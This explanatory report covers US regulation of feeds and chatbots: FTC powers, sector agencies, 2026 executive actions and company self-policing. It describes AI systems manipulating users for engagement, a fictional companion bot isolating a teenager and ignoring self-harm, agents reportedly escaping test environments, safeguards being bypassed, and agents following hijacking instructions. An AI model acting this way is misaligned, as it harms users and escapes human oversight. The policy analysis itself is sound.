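# Why the United States has no dedicated regulator for interactive algorithms, and what proposals for a federal agency contain

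## What interactive algorithms are and what a regulator would do

An interactive algorithm is software that chooses what to show or say to a person and adjusts to that person's responses. Examples include social media feeds, search engines, chatbots and AI companions (chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner). The United States has dedicated regulators for food, drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants, but not for interactive algorithms. A dedicated regulator is a public body whose main legal task is to oversee one industry or technology, with power to make and enforce rules for it. Several federal agencies can act against particular harms from interactive algorithms, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection and competition agency. No single agency can set rules for these products, inspect them and approve them. Members of Congress have proposed several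 designs for such an agency, but none has become law.

### The feedback loop

An interactive algorithm, such as a feed or chatbot, takes people's reactions to its output as its next input. The word "algorithm" alone covers far more. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (Fitsilis, 2020) uses a 1983 programming textbook's definition of an algorithm as a finite series of instructions, each with a clear meaning, that take finite effort and time to carry out. A cooking recipe fits that definition, even though it doesn't change in response to the people who eat the meal.

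Suppose a feed has two kinds of post in stock, cooking videos and political quarrels, and a new user about whom it holds no information. For each kind it stores one number, the estimated chance that this user will watch to the end. Both numbers start at 0.30. The feed picks a quarrel at random, and the user watches all of it. The software records a 1 (a skipped post would count as 0) and moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward what happened:

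new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (response − old estimate)

For quarrels that gives 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.37. Cooking is still at 0.30, so the next post is another quarrel. If the user skips it, the estimate for quarrels drops to 0.333, which is still higher than cooking's, and the feed shows a third quarrel. Only if the user skips that one too does the estimate fall just below 0.30, and the feed then shows a cooking post. Commercial feeds track many more signals and deliberately mix in untried material, but they follow the same cycle of showing a post, recording the response, updating the prediction and picking again.

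A chatbot's developer collects users' ratings of its replies, such as a thumbs-up, and trains the model to make replies like the approved ones more likely. Users then rate the retrained model's replies, and over many rounds the replies shift toward what users approve of, which can include flattery.

Neither loop measures whether the person is better off. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, Critch and Russell (2023), two computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrate this problem with a fictional story. A tech giant releases an email helper that drafts replies and privately explains its reasoning to the user. When Julia invites a user to a party at eight, the helper suggests asking to come at nine. It explains that the user is seeing Kevin until 8:30 and advises not telling Julia, who might be jealous or offended. The software counts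 every suggestion the user sends as a success. Nervous users send more of them, so the helper increasingly gives advice that makes people nervous. After some years, a large part of the population has become anxious, secretive and quick to take offence. Nobody at the company designed this, and its staff later wish they had asked users how they felt about their email, as well as counting how much they used the product.

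The story illustrates how such harm could arise and why a well-meaning company might miss it, because the company's own measure of success goes up the whole time. The story is fiction, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. Critch and Russell name two general forms of the problem. In "deception", a system that learns from user feedback tricks people into thinking it is more helpful than it is. In "racketeering", a system that learns from engagement creates new problems for its users so that they rely on it more. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings most directly risks deception, while a product whose success is measured by usage, like the email helper, most directly risks racketeering.

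### Lead in food

Critch and Russell use the example of lead in food to explain why interactive algorithms might be a matter for government. Small amounts of lead can slowly build up in the body and cause mental health problems, even though no diner could detect the lead in any particular meal. If enough people are affected, the institutions that depend on mentally healthy people suffer as well. Shoppers cannot avoid lead they cannot detect, so someone else has to test the food. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies and tests food and drugs and requires grocery stores and pharmacies to keep legible records.

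In June 2023, Critch and Russell observed that the United States had no "pervasive and influential regulatory body for algorithms". Technology companies followed their own internal policies for protecting users, with little outside oversight. The Senate had begun to discuss a federal agency to regulate algorithms, and the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was compiling voluntary standards for AI. Privacy laws in the European Union and California were legally binding, but Critch and Russell suspected that, unless other places adopted similar laws, these would determine only where harmful algorithms operate, not whether they operate.

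The comparison with lead works well for invisibility and slow accumulation, but less well for testing. Lead is the same substance in every meal, and a chemist can measure it in a sample, whereas a feed differs for each user and has changed by the time a tester writes up the result. Scientists also agree that lead is harmful at low doses, but they still disagree about how much harm feeds do and to whom.

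Another invented story in *TASRA* shows how a careful test could fail. A chatbot that helps people talk about stress goes through a six-month trial, and users report large benefits and almost no regrets. But the trial did not recruit whole groups of friends. After release, the bot spreads to more than half of people in their twenties and gives friends in the same circle the same advice, to get some distance from their stressors. The friends find that they are all thinking of quitting, and they leave their jobs and colleges together. An ordinary drug trial would also miss this kind of effect, because it compares patients individually.

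Critch and Russell asked how a regulator could classify and test algorithms as the FDA does food, and suggested two starting points. The first was the Unified Modeling Language, a notation engineers use to diagram computer systems, including the points where people interact with them. A similar notation could give a regulator standard descriptions to sort into classes. The second was to have heavy use of computing power trigger oversight, with companies filing auditable reports on that use as they already do for money or controlled substances. They cited Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who told a Senate committee in April 2023 that companies should have to report large AI projects. His examples of "large" were more than 1,000 AI chips, 10²⁷ bit operations or 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

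An official can check a model's size. Size identifies frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, but it is a poor guide to what a product does to its users. The email helper could do all its damage with a fairly modest model and a billion customers. A diagram would show where the person enters the loop, but not how the loop affects that person. Critch and Russell propose, almost in passing, that companies with many users keep accounts of how they affect those users' well-being, subject to continual examination. This is closer to what the FDA does. They concede that judging these effects at the scale of a society will probably take a new discipline that draws on control theory, economics, law and political theory.

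### The powers a regulator can hold

In another *TASRA* story, a worried employee persuades a company to let in an outside auditor. The auditor cannot understand the company's automated testing system, no regulation requires the system to be understandable, and the auditor finds no fault. The auditor lacked legal power. A full regulator can hold six kinds of legal power, and the FDA has each of them for at least some products.

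| Power | What it lets an agency do | FDA example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Demand data and reports from companies | Drug makers must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days |
| Rulemaking | Issue rules that bind companies with the force of law | A regulation caps lead in bottled water at five parts per billion |
| Premarket approval or licensing | Keep a product off the market until it passes official review, or require permission that the agency can later withdraw | No company may sell a new drug before the FDA accepts the evidence that it is safe and works; vaccine makers need a licence, which the FDA can revoke |
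| Inspection | Enter premises and examine what is there | Inspectors visit drug factories and go through equipment and production records |
| Penalties | Punish violations, directly or through the courts | The FDA can fine medical device makers and tobacco sellers; for many other offences the Justice Department goes to court |
| Recall | Order a product off the market | Since 2011 the FDA has been able to order recalls of dangerous food |

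The FDA's powers are less uniform than the phrase "an FDA for algorithms" suggests. A manufacturer can sell a new biscuit without approval, provided the ingredients are acceptable, whereas a new drug usually needs years of trials first. The FDA can only request a recall of most drugs, although it can withdraw its approval. Its limit on lead in bottled water is binding, but the lead limits it issued for baby food in January 2025 are guidance.

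Food and drugs are regulated differently, so anyone who proposes regulating algorithms like them has to specify which model they mean. Under the food model, companies release products without prior approval, and the agency relies on general rules, inspections and recalls. The drug model puts the burden of proof on the company before release. Recall is easier for a feed than for a pill, since a company can often restore last week's version of its software in hours but can't retrieve pills that patients have swallowed. Approval is harder for a feed because the product keeps changing. Unless the agency required a new application for every adjustment to the ranking formula, its approval would soon apply to a version no longer in use.

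Proposals for AI agencies often combine most of these powers. In *A Federal AI Authority*, a page from a congressional campaign in Massachusetts, Poulos proposes a single agency that would write rules, issue subpoenas, audit companies and fine them. Frontier models above a set threshold and high-risk systems in regulated fields would need the agency's approval before release, and the agency could later revoke it.

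### Departments, commissions and standards bodies

The design of a regulator includes both its powers and who controls the people using them. The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* (2014) sorts most federal agencies into executive and independent agencies. Executive agencies answer directly to the president. The main examples are the cabinet departments, and a regulator can sit inside one. The FDA, for example, belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at will. Congress has designed independent agencies, such as the FTC, to be partly shielded from the president.

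Congress's research arm gives six common marks of independence, and an agency can count as independent without having all of them:

- the president may remove its leaders only for cause, meaning some kind of misconduct;
- a board or commission runs it, often with a cap on the seats one party can hold;
- it can send its views on legislation to Congress without White House clearance;
- it can issue rules without White House review;
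- it submits its budget request directly to Congress;
- it can go to court without relying on the Justice Department.

Two of these have weakened. The exemption from White House review of rules came from an executive order, so a president could end it without Congress, and President Trump did so in February 2025. The Supreme Court then weakened protection from removal. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026, it held that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), expects the same to apply to most commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue companies, a description that fits almost any regulator. A separate ruling the same day made an exception for the Federal Reserve. Congress can still require a quorum, or a supermajority vote that would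 give the minority party's members a say.

The term "independent agency" thus means less than it did when lawmakers drafted many of the existing proposals. By October 2026 the FTC's chairman was in line to be a vice chair of a new White House task force on AI under the Director of National Intelligence, according to the *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). The Massachusetts campaign page already includes a fallback in which its proposed authority would rely on dedicated funding, staggered terms, binding standards for decisions and a parallel tier of state regulators if the courts bar protection from removal.

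Unlike a regulator, a standards body publishes methods and benchmarks that companies may adopt but cannot be compelled to follow. NIST is the American example. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST's page on the unit. CAISI's tools are guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with companies. More expertise would not make NIST a regulator, because an agency can issue binding rules only if Congress has given it that power by statute. A technical mission does not keep politics out either. In November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News) described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research and whose staff were reporting to the White House.

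### The position in December 2026

Congress has many bills before it but has not created a dedicated regulator. By September 2026, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of measures to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's framework for AI models a de facto licensing system, though the government had not published the framework and outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In November, the Democrats won both chambers, and they will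 take control in January 2027. Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, had campaigned for a federal agency to regulate frontier models (Marwick, *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, 2026). It is unclear what the new majority will do. Some incoming House committee leaders were already lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

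## What federal agencies can already do

The FTC comes closest to a general regulator of feeds and chatbots. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress added those words in 1938 and did not limit them to any particular technology, so they cover chatbots too. The FTC has authority over nearly every company that runs an interactive algorithm, though not over banks, airlines or most non-profits. It mostly proceeds against one company at a time, after something has gone wrong.

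### Deception and unfairness

Legally, a company deceives consumers if what it says or leaves out would probably mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent. Many of its AI cases allege deception. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product worked as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Deception depends on what a company tells people, so it is hard to bring this kind of case against a company that promises nothing about its feed.

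The FTC's authority over unfair practices covers a company's conduct regardless of how it advertises. Since 1994, the FTC Act has required the agency to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

An FTC case against the email helper that made its users anxious and secretive in Critch and Russell's story would have the most difficulty with the first part of the test, substantial harm. In a 1980 policy statement that still guides its cases, the FTC accepted that a small harm to very many people can be substantial, but also that emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. It looks for lost money or damaged health, so it would have to link the helper to something like diagnosed anxiety disorders and prove that the helper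 caused them. The second part favours the FTC, because users couldn't reasonably avoid a harm they couldn't detect. The company would answer the third part with figures on how much time the product saves.

The test has worked better against specific design choices, such as default settings, which are much easier to prove and to change than gradual shifts in a ranking formula. In 2022 the FTC alleged that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had acted unfairly by turning on voice and text chat with strangers by default for children and teenagers. Epic agreed to turn it off by default.

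### From investigation to order

An FTC case usually begins in private. Staff send the company a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. If they think the company has broken the law, they ask the commissioners to vote on a complaint. The company can fight the complaint before the FTC's administrative judge or in federal court, but most companies settle. In a consent order, the company admits no wrongdoing but accepts duties that typically last 20 years.

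A consent order matters more than the case that led to it, because a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act usually carries no fine. Breaking an order can bring a fine of more than $50,000 per violation, and violations can number in the millions. Facebook accepted an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. Each order sets rules for only one company, so its competitors remain free to do what the order forbids.

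The FTC can also reverse its own orders. In December 2024 it finalised an order barring Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated customer reviews. A year later the agency, under new leadership, set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

The harshest remedy in these orders is deletion of the algorithm. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and, according to the FTC, misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC made the company delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had built with them. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built on data collected from children without their parents' consent. The FTC required this because deleting only the data would have let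 each company keep the valuable algorithms it had built from it.

The deletion remedy depends on how a company got its data. If a feed was trained on lawfully collected clicks, the FTC cannot cite improper data collection as a reason to delete it, however badly the feed affects users. Applying the remedy to a frontier model would also be a far larger step than applying it to a photo app. The company cannot simply remove one group's data from a trained model, so it might have to retrain it from scratch.

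### The companion inquiry

Section 6(b) of the FTC's statute also lets it order companies to file special reports for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. On September 11, 2025, it sent such orders about AI companions to Alphabet, Meta, Snap, OpenAI, xAI and Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI companion app. Meta's Instagram received a separate order. Fortune (2025) reported that the FTC wanted to know what the companies had done to evaluate the safety of companions, to limit use by and harm to children and teenagers, and to warn users and parents.

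The FTC also ordered the companies to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. These questions are about the feedback loop itself, and no outsider could answer them. A 6(b) study ends in a report, and sometimes in ideas for later cases, but it does not change what a company may do. The FTC's previous big study of this kind, on social media and video streaming, began in December 2020 and produced its report in September 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT was released.

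A year after the companion orders, the FTC confirmed that it had opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported the news alongside incidents in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI agents had escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the investigation draws on the companion study, but unlike the study, it can end in a complaint. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC, states that the FTC is looking at possible unfair or deceptive acts and may issue formal demands for information.

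### Why the FTC seldom makes rules

One rule could do the work of many consent orders, and the FTC does have the power to write rules against unfair or deceptive practices. Most agencies can publish a proposal, read the public's comments and issue a final rule. For this kind of rule, the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 and a 1980 amendment put the FTC through a longer procedure:

1. It publishes an advance notice describing the problem and possible approaches, sends it to committees in both chambers of Congress, and takes comments.
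2. It publishes a proposed rule and explains why it believes the practice is "prevalent". For a rule with large economic effects, it must also analyse costs, benefits and alternatives at this stage.
3. It offers a hearing before a presiding officer, where interested parties can cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts.
4. It issues the final rule with a further analysis. Companies can then challenge it in an appeals court, which strikes the rule down if the record lacks substantial evidence.

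The FTC proposed its rule on funeral prices in 1975 and issued it in 1982. A more recent rule, against impersonating businesses and government agencies, took a little over two years, but it had almost no opponents. Many opposed a rule requiring companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck it down days before it was due to take full effect, because the FTC had skipped the preliminary cost analysis. The agency had first estimated that the rule's effects would fall below the $100 million threshold for requiring one.

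The FTC came closest to a general rule on algorithms in August 2022, when it published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on "commercial surveillance." It asked the public 95 questions, several of them about automated decisions and harm to teenagers. It had still not proposed a rule when its leadership changed in January 2025.

Congress can exempt the FTC from this procedure for a particular subject by passing a statute, as it did for children's privacy in 1998. The resulting rule requires a parent's consent before an online service for children collects data from anyone under 13. It doesn't govern what a chatbot tells a child once the parent has agreed, and it doesn't protect children 13 or older.

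Part of the longer procedure stems from the FTC's 1978 proposal to limit television advertising of sugary foods during children's programmes, which Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts. *The Washington Post* scoffed that the proposal would make the agency a "great national nanny". Food companies, broadcasters and advertisers lobbied hard, and Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, closing the agency for a day in May 1980. The law that reopened it added the advance notice and the cost analysis. It also barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for a rule restricting children's advertising. That bar still applies and would probably cover a rule against advertisements aimed at children inside a companion app.

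In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that give people answers. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the proposal as a response to alleged political bias. A policy statement announces how the agency intends to interpret existing law. Because it is not legally binding, the FTC can issue it without following the Magnuson-Moss procedure, and a later commission can withdraw it just as easily.

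### Refunds, staff and budget

For decades the FTC went straight to federal court and asked judges both to stop a practice and to make the company repay its customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section of law the FTC relied on allows only injunctions, not repayment. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in that case to pay $1.27 billion.

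The FTC can still get refunds, but more slowly. If the company broke a specific rule, the agency can ask a court for the money. Otherwise it must first win an order in its own tribunal, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Many scams meet that standard, but it is poorly suited to a feed whose harm emerged from training and surprised its developers.

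The agency is also small for its job, which covers mergers, fraud, privacy and advertising across most of the economy. In 1979 it had more than 1,700 staff. In May 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told a House subcommittee that the staff had shrunk from 1,315 to 1,221 since the start of the fiscal year, with a target of about 1,100. For fiscal 2026 the FTC requested $383.6 million, which is a tenth less than the $425.7 million of the year before and less than Alphabet's revenue for a single day.

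### Agencies for single sectors

Other agencies have firmer powers over algorithms in their own fields.

| Field | Agency | What it can do about an algorithm | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | FDA | Review software that a company sells to diagnose or treat illness | Usually before sale |
| Credit | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Make lenders give refused applicants specific reasons, even when software made the decision | During examinations of large lenders, or after a violation |
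| Hiring | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Sue private employers whose software discriminates | After a complaint |
| Vehicles | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Order the recall of cars with unsafe driving software | After sale |
| Securities | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Examine and sue brokers and advisers whose software works against their clients | During examinations, or after a violation |

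In 2023 a tutoring company paid $365,000 to settle the employment commission's claim that its software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The same year, under pressure from the vehicle regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autopilot system and issued the repair as a software update.

The SEC came closest to regulating the feedback loop. In July 2023 it proposed requiring brokers and advisers to find and neutralise conflicts of interest in any software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. Its concerns included trading apps that earn money when customers trade often and learn which prompts make them trade. The industry objected that the proposal covered nearly any use of a computer, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025.

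Each agency's authority depends on what a company sells or does. Suppose that, over some months, a video feed comes to show a girl little but dieting posts because she watches them to the end. She hasn't bought a medical device or applied for a loan or a job, so the feed falls to the FTC by default.

A general chatbot raises a different difficulty because it will discuss a rash, a mortgage and a share price. The FDA decides whether software is a medical device largely by its intended use, which it judges mostly from the maker's claims. A company that advertises a chatbot as a treatment for depression is subject to FDA oversight. It can usually avoid that oversight by advertising much the same software, with nearly the same effects on users, as a friendly companion that helps with everyday stress, because Congress in 2016 excluded general wellness software from the definition of a device.

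### NIST and CAISI

NIST works across all these sectors, but only through voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, sets no limit on any particular harm. It divides a company's work on AI risk into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Under the framework, someone in the company should be responsible for the risks, and the staff should identify them, test for them and address what they find.

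CAISI tests AI models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that would derail them from the user's task. CAISI could only publish this result, whereas a drug regulator with a comparable one could have kept the product off the market.

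State law can give legal effect to voluntary federal standards. Texas, for instance, gives companies a defence against claims under its AI law if they substantially follow NIST's framework.

### The June order and the export controls

The most forceful federal action on AI in 2026 came from outside these agencies' ordinary powers. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places it in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity, and the order's contents support that grouping.

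The order set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and identifying "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to those models up to 30 days before release. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* says the early access is for "trusted partners", who would use it to strengthen their defences. The order disclaims any intention of requiring licences or preclearance. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order, while Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the administration had belatedly rediscovered something it "hastily dismantled in its first year".

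Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to get approval before letting foreign nationals use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That law normally governs exports of weapons parts, advanced chips and technical know-how, and has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had extended it from the transfer of technology to the use of a model.

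As written, the order left Americans free to use both models. But the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that evening. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other models already on the market could do the same, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed the company in an open letter. An unnamed White House official described the controls as a last resort after officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate.

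About two weeks later, Lutnick decided that the safeguards were good enough for trusted partners. In a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, he dropped the licence requirement for named organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Both models returned to general use on July 1.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. The accord creates no legally binding rules, as *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

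A White House task force oversees the accord. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and the FTC's Ferguson is a vice chair. The accord contained no dates, but the task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

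The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish any work. The companies choose the auditors and write the standards. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post, the only control the White House described in any detail concerns models that get into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor assigned to check for that would have little reason to examine how a chatbot affects a lonely user.

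The FTC might still give the promises some legal force. A company that publicly commits to an outside audit and then skips it may have deceived its customers, if the FTC can show that the commitment mattered to them. Ferguson, who helps oversee the accord, would also have a say in whether to bring such a case against one of its signatories.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner called the framework de facto licensing in an October 2026 article for the legal site Lawfare, and makes the case at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step creates a licence, but that the steps together amount to one. Every developer learned from the export controls what could happen to a company that displeased the government. On June 26, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released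 GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked for this. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Critics on the right reached much the same view as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order that same month as a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the export-control directive a failure to adhere to the rule of law. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" whose rules are never spelled out.

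Anthropic's models were already on the market when Commerce acted in response to a particular security finding, so that episode looks more like a recall. The GPT-5.6 episode is better evidence for the argument, because OpenAI held back a broad release at the government's request and waited for its agreement. No law obliged OpenAI to do this, but the White House official's remark about a last resort suggests what might follow a refusal, and OpenAI had just seen Commerce act against its main rival.

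In June and July 2026, two companies appear to have needed the government's permission in practice to offer their best models to the public. It is much less certain whether this has become an established system. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it confidential. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked for its release on behalf of a group of advocacy organisations. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer who declines to take part loses anything.

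If this is licensing, it lacks most of what makes a licence tolerable to companies. A drug maker knows the standard its evidence has to meet, gets reasons when the FDA turns it down, and can appeal. Here the standard for covered models is classified. The legal basis is also weak. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully impose preclearance without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Export-control law provides some statutory basis, but it was written for foreign access to technology, and it is doubtful that it fits a domestic product launch. Conner wants Congress to replace the arrangement with a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

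The arrangement is also narrow because it selects models by their ability to attack computers. A companion app could do great harm to its users and still fall outside it.

### A companion chatbot and a teenager

In an invented example, a start-up turns a freely available model into a companion app, trains it on session length, and advertises it as "a safe friend who's always there". Dana, who is 15, talks to her companion every night for seven months. It has learned that she stays longer when she is upset with her friends, and it encourages her to see less of them. When she writes about hurting herself, it stays in character and doesn't direct her to help, and she ends up in hospital.

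No federal agency had to review the app before its launch. The FDA would have had authority over it if the start-up had marketed it as a treatment for depression, but the start-up marketed it as a friend. CAISI might have tested the underlying model if its developer had agreed, but could not have stopped the release. The framework for frontier models does not apply because the start-up did not sign the White House accord and its modest model is not useful for hacking.

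The FTC could have acted during the seven months. The unfairness test covers practices "likely to cause" injury, so the agency doesn't have to wait until a user is hospitalized. But it would have had to know about the problem, and no federal rule requires companion app developers to report harm to users, as drug makers must. The FTC could have sent the start-up a 6(b) order, as it did to the big companies in 2025, but only if it had heard of the start-up. It would more likely have learned of the problem from a parent's complaint or a newspaper.

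Afterwards, the FTC can act on two grounds, deception and unfairness. Deception is easier to prove because the company called the app safe, and internal documents may show that it never checked. For unfairness, damage to health counts as substantial injury, and few judges would hold that a 15-year-old could reasonably have avoided an app designed to keep her talking. The company would reply that most users feel less lonely and that Dana was unwell before she downloaded the app. It would probably also argue that free speech protects the chatbot's words. The children's privacy rule does not apply because Dana is over 12.

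In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement in which NGL, an anonymous messaging app, agreed to stop serving users under 18. In January 2025 the commission referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing risks and harms to young users. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented.

A settlement with the start-up might similarly ban users under 18, or require age checks and a procedure for users in crisis. It would last for 20 years and bind only this company. The start-up would probably pay no fine for a first violation, and Dana's family would receive money from the FTC only if the agency used the slow process that *AMG* left open.

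Her parents can't sue under the FTC Act, because only the agency can. They would have to rely on state law, as a Florida mother did in 2024 when she sued Character Technologies after the death of her 14-year-old son. That case settled in January 2026, nearly two years after he died.

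## How companies police their own algorithms

No agency reviewed the companion app in Dana's case before its launch, so any checks were left to the start-up. The same is true of nearly every feed and chatbot in the United States. Companies set their software's goals, test it, write the rules for what it may show or say, and decide when to change those rules. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have published a fair amount about how they do this. Much of what else is known comes from leaks and lawsuits.

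### Who decides what the software aims for

Meta predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways and combines the predictions into a score, according to its Transparency Center website. Human judgement comes in mainly when the predictions are combined, because someone has to decide how much weight a comment gets compared with a like. Product managers and engineers propose these weights and try them in A/B tests, in which a small share of users gets the new version and everyone else keeps the old one. A team whose goal is more comments will usually want to launch the version that produces more of them.

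Meta's staff assess a new feature's risks to privacy and safety before it launches. For years, human reviewers had to sign off. In May 2025, NPR cited internal documents in reporting that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, but the documents showed that it was also considering automating reviews of risks to young people.

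Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, can overrule the company's staff, and other shareholders can't outvote him because his shares carry about 61 percent of the votes. In 2019 Instagram suspended filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to a complaint that state attorneys general filed in 2023, staff consulted outside experts and proposed a permanent ban, which Zuckerberg rejected in 2020, citing demand for the filters and a lack of data showing harm. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals over particular posts and can order the company to restore or remove them, but it can't order a change to a ranking formula.

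OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document first released in 2024, describes how the company's models should behave and includes a rule against flattering users. Staff turn such aims into reward signals, the scores that steer a model's training. Before a release, they run automated tests, have experienced colleagues chat with the model, and try it on a small share of users.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group advised the company's leaders on the gravest dangers, and the board could reverse the leaders' decisions. That version covered biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The 2023 version had also covered persuasion, which is much closer to what a feed or a companion chatbot does to a person, but OpenAI moved it out of the framework and left it to the Model Spec and its usage policies.

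### Content rules, age checks and parental controls

Meta's Community Standards list what people may not post, such as threats or offers to sell drugs. Software finds most of the violations that Meta acts on, and human reviewers handle harder cases. Chatbot makers train rules about the chatbot's own replies into the model and often add a filter that checks the conversation. A company can loosen either kind of rule at any time. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States, and it limited its software to looking for severe violations, leaving lesser ones for users to report.

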